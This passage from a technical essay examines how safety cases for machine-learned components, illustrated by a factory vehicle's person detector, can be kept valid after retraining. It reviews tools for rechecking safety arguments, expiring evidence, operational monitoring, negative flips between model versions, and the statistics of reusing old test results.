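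The case study is a detector that uses laser scans, taken ten times a second, on a car limited to 40 km/h. When the detector misses a car ahead, a tracking program keeps that car's track, but drops it after nine missed frames in a row. Five more frames without braking can cause a crash, so the pattern to avoid is 14 or more missed frames out of at most 55. In ordinary scenes, the detector misses the car ahead in at most 6.7% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. In crowded scenes, the limit is 11.0% and the chance is about 2.06 × 10⁻³, roughly 180 times higher. The final figure for crashes is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which at ten frames a second would allow one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The example therefore illustrates the method but would not justify putting the car on the road.

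Suppose retraining raised the limit for ordinary scenes to 11.0% as well. The manufacturer would put the new number into the formula, and the final figure would rise to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, 21 times higher. Showing the size of the change is an advantage over a diagram that shows only that a box has become doubtful.

But the formula relies on assumptions about the new model's errors, and the weakest is that they are independent. Salay and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, where a given car is detected in every frame or in none, a miss rate of 6.7% means a 6.7% chance of never detecting the car, nearly 6,000 times the calculated figure. Retraining might leave the miss rate unchanged but concentrate the misses on fewer vehicles. The formula would then give the same figure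 as before, even though the car using the detector had become much more dangerous.

ISCaP also needs a claim that the listed patterns include every dangerous error the component could make. The case study counts only missed cars and assumes that the detector correctly locates every car it detects. A new model that detected every car but put some in the wrong lane would get an excellent score. Salay and colleagues define this claim in terms of the errors the particular component can produce, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that retraining directly affects only the single-frame claims. They also assume that the test frames represent real driving and that the rest of the car works as designed.

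The test data can affect the calculated risk more than the model does. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in crowded scenes (4.5%) than in ordinary ones (5.2%). The limit for crowded scenes is higher only because the team had 67 crowded frames to test on, against 1,479 ordinary ones. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the calculated error risk, so a manufacturer who wanted a lower figure would do better to collect more crowded frames than to retrain the model.

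*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), proposes giving each learned component a contract that states the assumptions made about its inputs and surroundings and what its outputs should provide to the rest of the system. An update that still satisfies the contract may need only local re-assurance, meaning new evidence about the component itself, but an update that changes what passes between the component and the rest of the system may invalidate several claims elsewhere.

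Such a contract would probably have caught the slow detector, which the original factory argument missed, because Zheng and colleagues want contracts to cover response times. They also list consistency over time, which could include a limit on how many frames in a row the detector may miss.

The contract must still include every property of the model's errors that something else relies on. Version 1.1 might miss fewer than 1 person in 1,000, as promised, but most of the people it misses might be crouching beside the racks. Suppose the site manager had allowed this because version 1.0 had never missed anyone crouching there. That permission relied on a fact the contract didn't cover, so the update could meet the contract and still make the floor unsafe. The manufacturer must also show that the new model meets the contract. For a learned model, this usually means testing a sample of scenes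 and assuming that real scenes are similar. Zheng and colleagues themselves list modular re-assurance after an update among the subjects that need stronger theory.

### What engineers do in practice

The best evidence about industrial practice is fairly old. In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) questioned people who had analysed how changes affect safety evidence. They recruited through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts between November 2013 and January 2014, and kept 97 of 129 responses. The respondents came from 16 fields, of which aerospace was the largest, and had worked in 28 countries under 47 safety standards. The sample was not random, and people who care about the subject were presumably more likely to answer.

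When a safety case changed, 56.1% of those who answered the question traced the consequences without any automation, for example by reading documents and asking colleagues. The share was 68.1% for assumptions and operating conditions, the highest for any of the 14 kinds of document in the survey, and 31.5% for source code. De la Vara and colleagues found the result for assumptions worrying because poor handling of a changed assumption had contributed to the loss of Ariane 5. In the factory, the boxes that correspond to assumptions and operating conditions are C2 and A1.

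The most frequent complaint was a lack of adequate tools, which half of the respondents said they faced in most or all of their projects. Between them, they named 98 different tools, including Word and Excel. More experienced engineers reported only slightly fewer difficulties.

The survey's most troubling result is that 28.8% of those who answered said changes to other evidence had never affected their safety cases, or had done so in only a few projects. A safety case refers to hundreds of other documents, so one would expect it to change often. De la Vara and colleagues offer three explanations. Engineers may finish changing the other documents before they write the safety case, the changes may not matter to the argument, or companies may be failing to update their safety cases properly. We can't tell from the survey which of these is happening. The first is not very reassuring either,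 because an author who writes the case at the end is more likely to look for evidence that the finished system is safe than for reasons to change it.

Kokaly and colleagues report two further findings from *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*. Engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis, and they found it easier to work out how a change affected the code than how it affected requirements, specifications and tests. When de la Vara and colleagues asked what would improve the analysis, the most common specific answer was better tools, followed by better records of what depends on what. Neither study dealt specifically with learned models. When a model is retrained, engineers lose the advantage they had with code, because nobody can read the change.

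## Rechecking the argument by software, before release and in operation

More than half of the engineers in the survey by de la Vara and colleagues traced changes through their safety cases by hand. Much of that work consists of repeating the same checks after every change, such as whether the floor is still bright enough or whether the test report belongs to the detector now on the vehicle. A program can do these checks if someone first puts them in a form it can evaluate. Several research groups have therefore tried turning the evidence and assumptions in an argument into formulas, or into measured quantities with thresholds.

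The translation is useful in itself because it turns "the layout and lighting of floor A", which no program can test, into conditions that can be measured, such as "at least 200 lux everywhere on the floor during working hours", which a light meter can test. If the factory dims its lamps below that level for the night shift, the check fails on the first evening, even if nobody remembers C2.

### Formulas for a factory vehicle

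Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, worked on a real driverless carrier similar to the invented factory vehicle. The carrier's camera can trigger an emergency brake. Corridor widths and driving speeds differ between factories, so a safety argument that holds in one factory may fail in another.

The method starts from a snapshot that a certification authority could examine. It contains the learned component with the software around it, the safety case in GSN, and the documents behind each piece of evidence. The check begins when there is a sign that a change is coming or has already happened, such as an accident report, a new factory layout, a new regulation, or a near-collision recorded by the vehicle's monitors. The program goes straight to the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the diagram and tests whether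 each is still true, whereas Kelly and McDermid's method follows the arrows through the whole diagram.

For this to work, engineers have to write those items as formulas or metrics. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that false alarms, in which the detector reports an object that does not exist, affect only the vehicle's performance and not its safety. That holds only if nothing is following too closely when the vehicle brakes. Leaving out a condition about combining the sensors, their formula is

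d(t) ≥ B and a false alarm at time t → d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T,

where d is the gap to whatever is following, B is the follower's maximum braking distance, and T is the longest time the factory vehicle needs to stop. In words, if the follower keeps its braking distance, it will not hit a vehicle that stops for no reason.

Each term in the formula has *semantic tags*, which are keywords stored in a database. The tags for B are "rear-agent" and "braking distance", and the tags for the false alarm are "false positive" and "detection". If the factory buys heavier forklifts, an engineer can search for "rear-agent" and find this formula, even though it is in a part of the argument about the camera. After retraining, a search for "detection" finds the same formula. The program can then evaluate it with the new values. A line of Python is enough for simple formulas, but complex ones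 need a theorem prover.

The formulas in a safety case need to be written as carefully as its sentences. This one covers only the time until the vehicle in front has stopped. Suppose a forklift follows 1.8 metres behind, both vehicles travel at 2 metres per second and need 1.5 metres to brake, and the forklift driver takes a second to react. When the front vehicle stops, the forklift is still almost half a metre away, so the formula holds, but the forklift hits it about half a second later. Cheng and colleagues say they simplified the formula substantially. Counting the driver's reaction as part of B would repair it. Until someone made that change, the program would keep reporting that false alarms were harmless.

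The check can have three outcomes:

1. **Every item is still valid.** The engineer changes the stored parameter and closes the task. For example, a camera system that checks more frames per second notices an obstacle sooner, so the vehicle travels less far before it stops.
2. **An item has become invalid, but the team can restore it.** The engineers collect more data or repeat tests until the evidence meets its condition again. Tools that generate test cases can do part of this work.
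3. **The argument no longer fits the system.** If the manufacturer replaces a model that detects objects with one that assigns every pixel to a category, the new model makes different kinds of errors. People then have to redraw the argument.

The night-shift retraining would normally have the second outcome, because the 3,000 test scenes belong to version 1.0 and the manufacturer needs new ones. The method could also have caught the slow detector if the argument had stored the recognition time as a parameter, but the original diagram didn't include it. With that parameter, the program would have calculated a stopping distance of 2.2 metres for version 1.1 and compared it with the 2 metres available.

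Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that displays the GSN diagram, links it to a database and colours invalid evidence red. It can import results from a testing tool for neural networks, and an engineer can also set an item's status by hand. They demonstrated it on the emergency brake but did not measure how many affected items it found or missed, or how much time it saved. They recommend the method particularly for early prototyping, when the design still changes often, so it has not yet been shown to work on a certified vehicle.

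### Linking the argument to engineering models and tools

An engineer who searches by tag has to think of the right tag. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, in *Checkable Safety Cases*, avoid this by linking elements of the argument directly to the engineers' lists of hazards and requirements and to their design models. Their tool, FASTEN.Safe, runs five automated checks:

- If someone deletes an item, the tool warns about goals that still refer to it.
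- If someone adds a hazard or requirement, the tool warns that no goal covers it.
- If a requirement or the design changes, the tool generates the verification results again.
- If a requirement's integrity level changes, the tool checks that the levels of the requirements derived from it are still adequate.
- If the links between requirements change, the tool checks that the argument still follows them.

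The tool gives fewer false alarms than the algorithm by Kokaly and colleagues because it reacts only to changes that can affect a particular kind of claim. The example system drives a car through city intersections. When the engineers added a requirement for short-range cameras, the tool flagged that it was missing from the argument. They also deleted a requirement to detect potholes and small obstacles, because detecting them hurt the system's performance, and the tool reported a goal with a broken link. An engineer could make the argument consistent again by deleting that goal, but the car would still drive into potholes.

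These checks could easily miss retraining, because the design models describe components and their connections, and neither changes when a detector gets new weights. The most useful check for the night shift would compare the argument with the operational design domain, but Cârlan and colleagues had only planned it.

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 and found none that dealt with a changed assumption about the operating context. An engineer still had to check by hand every argument that depended on the assumption. Fifteen of the approaches found only the elements that a change affected directly, and nine gave no guidance on repairing the case. Most also flagged elements that were fine. The review lists checkable safety cases among the few that did not, but two of its three authors had helped to invent them.

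The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) runs the verification tools itself. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a car that parks itself and has a learned object detector that triggers the emergency brake. Engineers write the argument as a program, in which each rule consists of a goal and everything needed to establish it. Under one rule, the parking system is safe if its requirements are sound, its components are safe and the whole system passes its tests. ETB works through the rules, starts the tool each one needs, and returns either a complete set of claims or the step that failed.

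ETB distinguishes direct from indirect impacts. If someone edits the requirements, ETB always reruns the goals that use them directly, including the one that translates them into formal specifications. The goals for the object detector and the route planner use only the specifications, so ETB reruns them only if the specifications have changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a requirement should therefore require very little rechecking.

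Sorokin and colleagues worked through a change of requirements rather than a retraining. In their example, the test tool receives the location of the system under test as a text string. If a team saved a retrained detector in the old location, the string would stay the same, and Sorokin and colleagues do not explain how ETB would then detect the change. They call their experience preliminary. They describe connecting one testing tool, and they wrote the rules by hand. They used only goals and strategies from GSN, leaving out context and assumption elements. They did not show that the testing tool finds every failure.

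### Querying and reopening an argument

Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, translated the GSN standard into 468 statements and 58 logical rules that software can apply to an argument. A company that uses GPT could run a query for the goals whose context refers to that model, and would know where to look when the supplier replaces it. Another ready-made query finds solutions more than 180 days old.

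If an assumption is false, OntoGSN's rules mark the goals attached to it as false, but a true assumption does not make any goal true. Suppose a visitor walks onto floor A without a vest and an engineer marks A1 as false. OntoGSN would then mark G1 as false, which is a little too strong, because G1 no longer covers the floor but has not been refuted. OntoGSN's "in doubt" mark would be more accurate, but either mark would alert the people who rely on G1.

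Momcilovic and colleagues illustrate the system with an argument that a language model resists adversarial attacks. They used reasoning software to confirm that the rules do not contradict one another, and they collected comments from specialists. The program does not check whether any statement in the argument is true, so a person has to notice when a statement no longer holds and change how it is marked.

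A more ambitious plan is to have software reopen goals after a change. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers design, operation and later updates. During operation, the software reopens a goal when a monitor detects a broken assumption or when confidence in the goal falls below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, it sorts goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to replace first, using estimates of its cost and importance for safety.

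So far only part of the design stage exists. The example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when it becomes critical. Its controller follows hand-written rules, and the verified models contain no learned component. Engineers describe the robot in a mathematical model and list the properties to verify. Whenever they save that list, a plug-in reruns the verification program and writes a new GSN argument with one goal for each property. Engineers still have to manually add the marks for later monitoring and reopening.

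The robot example also shows how a check can miss the claim it is meant to test. Eleven of the robot's 17 properties only specify a value to calculate, such as the probability that the robot will enter a forbidden zone, and set no limit on it. If a change doubled that probability, the plug-in could just put the new figure into the argument. Another property is meant to ensure that the robot always switches to its cautious mode when radiation reaches warning level. But the printed formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in that mode while radiation is at warning level, so a robot that ignored nine warnings and obeyed the tenth would pass.

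### Evidence that expires

A query for evidence older than 180 days would not find a week-old report on a detector that the manufacturer replaced yesterday. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, therefore combines dates with versions. R-BED is a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and part of it is an Evidence Validity Register. For each item of evidence, the register records these details:

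- the claim that the evidence supports, and the test that produced it
- the exact configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data
- the conditions of the test and the date of the evidence
- a date for review and, where appropriate, a date on which the evidence expires
- the components on which the evidence depends, and how critical each one is

When a component changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. A default table then gives the consequence:

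| Size of the change | Evidence that depends critically on the component | Evidence for which the component is relevant | Evidence for which the component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

*Review* means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked *retest* can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but not a new decision or an increase in the system's authority. Once evidence is *invalid*, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever approved the system must reconsider the approval, because it can't outlast the evidence it depends on.

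In the factory, the 3,000 test scenes depend critically on the detector. If the manufacturer classified the night-shift retraining as major, the report would become invalid and G2 would be unresolved before the first vehicle left the workshop. The track tests would be unaffected as long as the register listed only the brakes and tyres as their dependencies.

Whether a change forces a retest depends on how people classify it, and a patch never does, even for critical evidence. OpenAI expected its flattering GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so a team working from the default table might have called it a patch and asked only for a review. Many small patches can also add up to a large change. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model this and advises organisations to set their own limit. For a learned model, it would be safer to call every change to the weights major until tests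 show otherwise, but then the table would save very little work.

Expiry dates help when a supplier changes a hosted model without notice. Nobody reports the change, so nobody uses the table to classify it, but the company must still repeat the test when the expiry date arrives. Until then, the company relies on evidence about a model it may no longer be using.

Srivastava's worked example uses an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and all the test results are also invented. A major change to the agent's model invalidates the evidence about refunds over the limit, and two other items then need review or retesting. A fourth item stays valid because it does not depend on the model. Srivastava wrote a short script that recalculates the figures, but the software package released for R-BED does not include the register. Srivastava states that no part of the method has been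 empirically validated. One of seven hypotheses still to be tested is that a team could keep such detailed records at an acceptable cost.

### Checking claims in operation

A safety case can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong while the model stays the same. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases* in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). This means continuing to test the design assumptions while the system is in use, and revising the argument when the results no longer support it. In the factory, a camera at the gate could count people without vests, and A1 would be in doubt as soon as the camera detected one.

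The proposal illustrated the idea with an example from aviation. According to Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, it came without a tool or a worked application, so it was unclear how to apply it. They credit it with tracing the consequences of a change through the argument, at least to some extent, which the other run-time approaches in their review did not do. Eight years after the proposal, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, still described extending safety cases to changes in operation as ongoing work. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, then proposed a framework that ties safety measurements to the main parts of a safety case and to the risk model behind them.

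UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, already requires a simpler form of this, called *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard mandates these indicators, which use data from operation to reveal protective measures that may not be working as planned. Each indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim. The quantity supports the claim as long as it stays on the right side of the threshold, and when it crosses over, the claim may be false. On an ordinary performance dashboard, a falling number need not cast doubt on any specific claim.

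The factory could use these indicators:

| Measured quantity | Threshold | Claim or assumption in doubt after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| People missed, as a share of hazardous scenes | 1 in 1,000 | G2, the miss rate |
| Time from a person appearing to the brake signal | 0.2 seconds | The goal about signal time added after the slow-detector problem |
| People on the floor without a vest | None | A1, the vests |
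| Light at floor level | At least 200 lux | C2, the lighting |

The first indicator measures what matters most, but it is the slowest to reveal a problem. If version 1.1 misses a person in 1 of every 100 hazardous scenes, ten times the permitted rate, and there are two such scenes a day, there is still a 55% chance that a month will pass without a miss. The vehicle may have hit someone before the indicator changes. The detector also can't count people it didn't see, so the factory needs a second sensor or a human observer to notice a miss.

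The time to the brake signal is a much better early warning because every encounter produces a measurement. An indicator based on it would probably reveal version 1.1's 0.35-second delay on the first night. The measurements of light and vests do not involve the detector, and they can show, before the detector makes a single mistake, that its evidence no longer applies. A manufacturer about to release an update should therefore choose some indicators that change before anyone is in danger.

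### Moving the idea to the most capable AI models

In December 2024 Carmen Cârlan and other researchers adapted dynamic safety cases to the most capable AI models. Lee and colleagues describe the result as a system that partly automates revising a safety case as the model and its use change. It combines checkable arguments like those in FASTEN.Safe with safety performance indicators, and links claims to current measurements. Cârlan's team demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities, a narrower test than running it through several updates of a deployed model.

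A claim of this kind is harder to monitor than one about the factory brake. The developer can repeat a cyberattack test on each new version and reopen the claim if the score passes a threshold. But the score measures only what the testers could get out of the model. A skilled attacker might get more, and do so on a private computer where no indicator would register it. Operational data, such as how often a filter blocks a harmful request, are probably more informative about safeguards that the developer runs itself.

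Lee and colleagues offer a general form of argument for models that keep changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Context claims state the version and the limits within which the system may operate. Four kinds of support sit below the top claim:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for releasing the update and, if necessary, reversing it.
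- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- The safety performance indicators remain within limits set in advance.
- Records show who checked and approved the revised safety case.

The evidence also needs dates and links to earlier versions. At the factory, nobody could have filled in the pattern without naming the update, so the new version number in the top claim would have prevented the mistake of leaving C1 at version 1.0.

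The comparison with the previous version is the weak part, because a test can fail to find a significant decline simply because the test is too small. Version 1.0 missed nobody in 3,000 scenes. If version 1.1 missed five people in another 3,000, its rate of 1 in 600 would be well above the limit in G2, yet the decline would not be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Lee and colleagues use a sounder rule in their pattern for systems without a known correct answer, which requires any increase in risk to stay below a margin fixed in advance. The continuous-evolution pattern would be safer with the same rule.

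The paper does not test the continuous-evolution pattern on a system that changes. Its case study compares two ways of evaluating government tenders, one with two human reviewers and one with a human and GPT-4o, and uses a different pattern, for systems without a known correct answer. The case study is therefore little evidence of how well the continuous-evolution pattern would work for a model that is updated every few weeks.

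### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Software can recheck a condition only after a person has stated it. If version 1.1 starts braking for shadows and a pallet slides off the vehicle, the formula about false alarms remains true, because it concerns only what is following behind. No tag or threshold relates to the pallet. FASTEN.Safe would prompt for a goal about falling loads only once someone had added that hazard to the list.

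Unrecorded dependencies cause the same trouble. The site manager who let people crouch beside the racks was relying on version 1.0's record of always seeing them there. If this dependency isn't in the Evidence Validity Register, a new detector has no effect on the manager's permission. Srivastava's rules require a retest after any change larger than a patch if the evidence has no listed dependencies, but this safeguard doesn't apply if the evidence lists five dependencies and omits a sixth.

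Some of the methods include partial remedies. Cheng and colleagues accept that an argument may have gaps, and suggest repeating some of the original tests even when every formula still holds. Srivastava reserves part of the monitoring effort for random audits and treats the absence of detected problems in an unmonitored part of the system as inconclusive. Reports of accidents and near-collisions can also reveal an unlisted hazard. Waymo's monitoring caught the school-bus fault this way, but only after the update was on the road.

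## Reusing old test evidence for the new model

A program can flag the factory's 3,000 test scenes as evidence about version 1.0, but people have to decide how much those scenes show about version 1.1. Fresh scenes are expensive because someone has to stage each encounter, film it and label the images, so a manufacturer that retrains every month will want to reuse its existing tests. It can do this in two ways, which can fail for different reasons. It can keep the old result and argue that the new version is at least as good, or it can run the new version on the stored images and count the misses again.

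### What a test without failures supports

If a detector misses a person with probability p in each scene, and the scenes are independent, it gets through n scenes without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 scenes the bound is 1 in 1,000, exactly the limit in G2. A single miss would have raised it to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the manufacturer would have needed roughly 4,740 scenes to get back under the limit. An assessor who wanted 99% confidence would have asked for 4,603 scenes without a miss.

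A retrained detector has its own p, and the results from the old scenes provide no information about it until someone links the two versions.

The formula also assumes that the scenes are independent. If the manufacturer filmed the same 30 workers a hundred times each at the same crossing, it has closer to 30 tests than 3,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to reason when an assessor doubts that the tests were independent, and the results are guaranteed to err on the pessimistic side.

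### Fewer misses, but different ones

Suppose the manufacturer also keeps a separate set of 10,000 labelled frames, each showing one person, and runs both versions on it:

| | Version 1.1 detects | Version 1.1 misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0 detects** | 9,973 | 7 |
| **Version 1.0 misses** | 12 | 8 |

Version 1.0 misses 20 people and version 1.1 misses 15, which is 25% fewer. Version 1.1 detects 12 of the people that version 1.0 missed, but it also misses 7 people that version 1.0 detected (negative flips).

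Nearly half of version 1.1's misses are therefore where nobody had reason to expect them. If these misses show workers crouching beside the racks, as the site manager allows, the floor has become more dangerous even though the score has improved. The misses may also be consecutive frames of one person, and at ten frames a second, seven in a row would leave that person undetected for 0.7 seconds. The 12 repaired misses might have been single frames from 12 separate encounters, in which the person would have been detected in the next frame anyway.

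There is also no good evidence that version 1.1 is better at all. The two versions agree on 9,981 frames, so only the 19 changes can help to choose between them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time (the exact two-sided p-value). With 19 changes, the split would have to be at least 15 to 4 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

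Flips are common even when nobody meant to change anything. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4%. If those differences split evenly, swapping one copy for the other would turn correct answers wrong on 5.2% of the images without changing the reported accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a 2012 design, with a far more accurate network still turned correct answers wrong on 3%.

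Training can reduce the number of flips. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model had got right. On a smaller network, this cut the flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all test images and barely changed the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut them further, to 1.70%, but needed about 15 times as many parameters, which is a lot to put on a factory vehicle.

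Adding categories increases negative flips. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured a negative flip rate of 9.15% on a standard image collection when the new model had to learn extra categories, and about 6% with their own training method. They explain that new categories narrow the gap between the score for the right answer and the score for the runner-up, so a slight shift in the scores is enough to change the answer. A factory detector that learns to recognise forklifts as well might therefore miss a few people it used to detect.

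The newest figures come from Sheng and Lu (2026), *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which studied real releases of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems counted, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these, or at least 8% in every pair of versions. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, who count flips as a share of all test items. One flip outside programming came on a question about the loudest animal on Earth, where the old model chose the blue whale and the new one chose the howler monkey.

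Sheng and Lu tested whether likely flips could be identified without knowing the right answer, using the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions had drifted apart on the same input. Confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the drift measures added the most on harder mathematics and code. No measure worked on every type of task, and combining the drift measures rarely helped. The flips were not just the problems that had been hardest for the old model, so a manufacturer can't catch them all by retesting old borderline cases.

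They outline a remedy, which is to send risky inputs back to the old model. The factory vehicle would then have to run two detectors, which could add delay, and would need a rule for choosing between them. The safety case would have to cover the combination, which neither version's test report describes.

### What a belief that the new system is better is worth

Regulators have long accepted "no worse than before" as an argument. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, mention the American route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and a French railway rule that a change must leave safety at least at its previous level. They then express the argument mathematically to find out how much it can support.

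Their model has an old system A and a new system B. Each has an unknown probability of failing when called on, which for the detector means missing a person in a hazardous scene. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need the assessor's full opinion about every possible pair of failure probabilities, and hardly anyone could honestly give that. Littlewood and colleagues ask for much less:

- a confidence, 1 − α, that A's failure probability is at most some value pA
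- a confidence, c, that B's failure probability is no higher than A's

Many different opinions fit those numbers. The method uses the one that gives the highest expected failure probability for B after B has passed n tests. It assumes that the tests are independent and typical of real use, and that both systems do the same job in the same environment.

Before any tests of B, and provided that c is larger than α, the worst case is

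1 − (c − α)(1 − pA).

Take an assessor who is 99% sure that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse. The formula gives 0.111, an expected failure on one demand in nine. This looks absurd, but the assessor has left a 10% chance that B is worse and has not said how much worse, so the method assumes that it always fails. Tests soon rule that out:

| Tests B has passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
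|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

The last two rows are almost the same because the result can't fall below pA. If the assessor will claim only "at most 1 in 1,000" for A, then the claim that B is no worse than A can't support a better figure for B, however many tests B passes. An assessor can get below this floor by giving A some chance of being perfect. People sometimes make that claim for small, heavily verified programs, but it would be hard to defend for a detector.

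For the factory, someone with no prior view who saw 12 misses fixed and 7 added would be about 87% confident that version 1.1 has the lower miss rate. If we generously assume that this confidence carries over from frames to whole scenes, and that the 3,000 clean scenes justify 95% confidence in version 1.0, the worst-case expected miss rate for version 1.1 is 18% before any new scenes are tested and about 1.07 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean ones. The second figure is still slightly above the limit in G2, and it is only an expected value, whereas the original argument had a 95% bound. If the factory dims the lamps at night, the environment has changed too and the calculation does not apply.

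Old evidence can even weaken this kind of argument. In one example, an assessor with a complete opinion about the old system, A, and 90% confidence in the replacement needs 100,000 clean tests to reach an expected failure probability of 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. The simple formula, which ignores A, supports the same figure at 99% confidence after 40,394 clean tests. The two results are not quite the same kind of quantity, but an assessor with that much doubt about the replacement might do better to leave the old system out.

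Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that seems cautious. An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might use the known distribution of A's failure probability as B's and update it with B's tests. In one of their examples, A's average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests, the shortcut gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ for B, while their worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times as high. The shortcut assumes that if A was poor, B is equally poor, which the clean tests make very unlikely. But B could be better than a poor A and still be only just good enough to keep passing.

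All this depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case in which anyone has estimated it. For a bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers make things better more often than worse. Whether that holds for retraining is an open question. More recent work, such as Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

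### Ten small losses

A comparison with the previous version needs a margin, because no test can show that two detectors are exactly equal. Suppose version 1.0 finds the person in 95% of frames and the manufacturer accepts any update that loses no more than half a percentage point. After ten updates, each correctly reported as within the margin, the detector may find the person in only 90% of frames, which is twice as many misses as version 1.0.

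Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It happens when each new drug has to be only slightly worse, at most, than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for it in medical software after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies release updates under a plan approved in advance. They simulated a long series of updates to a diagnostic model under several approval rules, with a margin of five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The final sensitivities were:

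| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model for ever | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first model only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved model, within an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update with the last approved model allowed sensitivity to fall by seven points in the first simulation. Always comparing with the first model prevents that, but once the models have improved substantially, an update much worse than the current one can still beat the original, so the improvement can be lost. The last rule did well in both simulations. It compares each candidate with the approved models in order, from oldest to newest, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 rounds.

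The protection is limited because Feng and colleagues assumed a stable population of patients. When they let conditions drift so that one model was better at first and another was better later, the last rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a model that was never updated. They doubt that any automatic rule can protect indefinitely and also approve good updates quickly, and they suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

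G2 offers a simpler defence against bio-creep, because its limit of 1 in 1,000 stays the same when the detector changes. Bio-creep arises from relative claims such as "no worse than the last version". A manufacturer could use relative tests for monthly releases as long as it also checks the absolute limit from time to time, on enough new scenes to detect a breach.

### Running the new model on the same scenes

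The manufacturer can run version 1.1 on the 3,000 stored scenes instead of arguing from the old result. This is a fair test the first time, provided none of those scenes got into the training data, but it becomes less fair with every use.

Suppose a team trains 20 candidate detectors, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and releases one that passes all 3,000 scenes. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and the test report for that candidate would look exactly like Sn1. This can happen without cheating if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes the test.

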